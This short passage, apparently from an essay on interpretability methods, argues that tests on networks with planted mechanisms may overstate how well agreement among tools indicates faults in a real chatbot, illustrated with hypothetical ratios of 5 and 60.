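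Even an unrepresentative test can limit what people claim. If planted mechanisms are easier to read than learned ones, agreement is probably weaker evidence on a real chatbot than on the test networks. A ratio of 5 on the test networks would then be a reason to doubt that agreement among the same tools is near proof on the chatbot. A ratio of 60 would be harder to apply to the chatbot, which may have faults that no one thought to plant.
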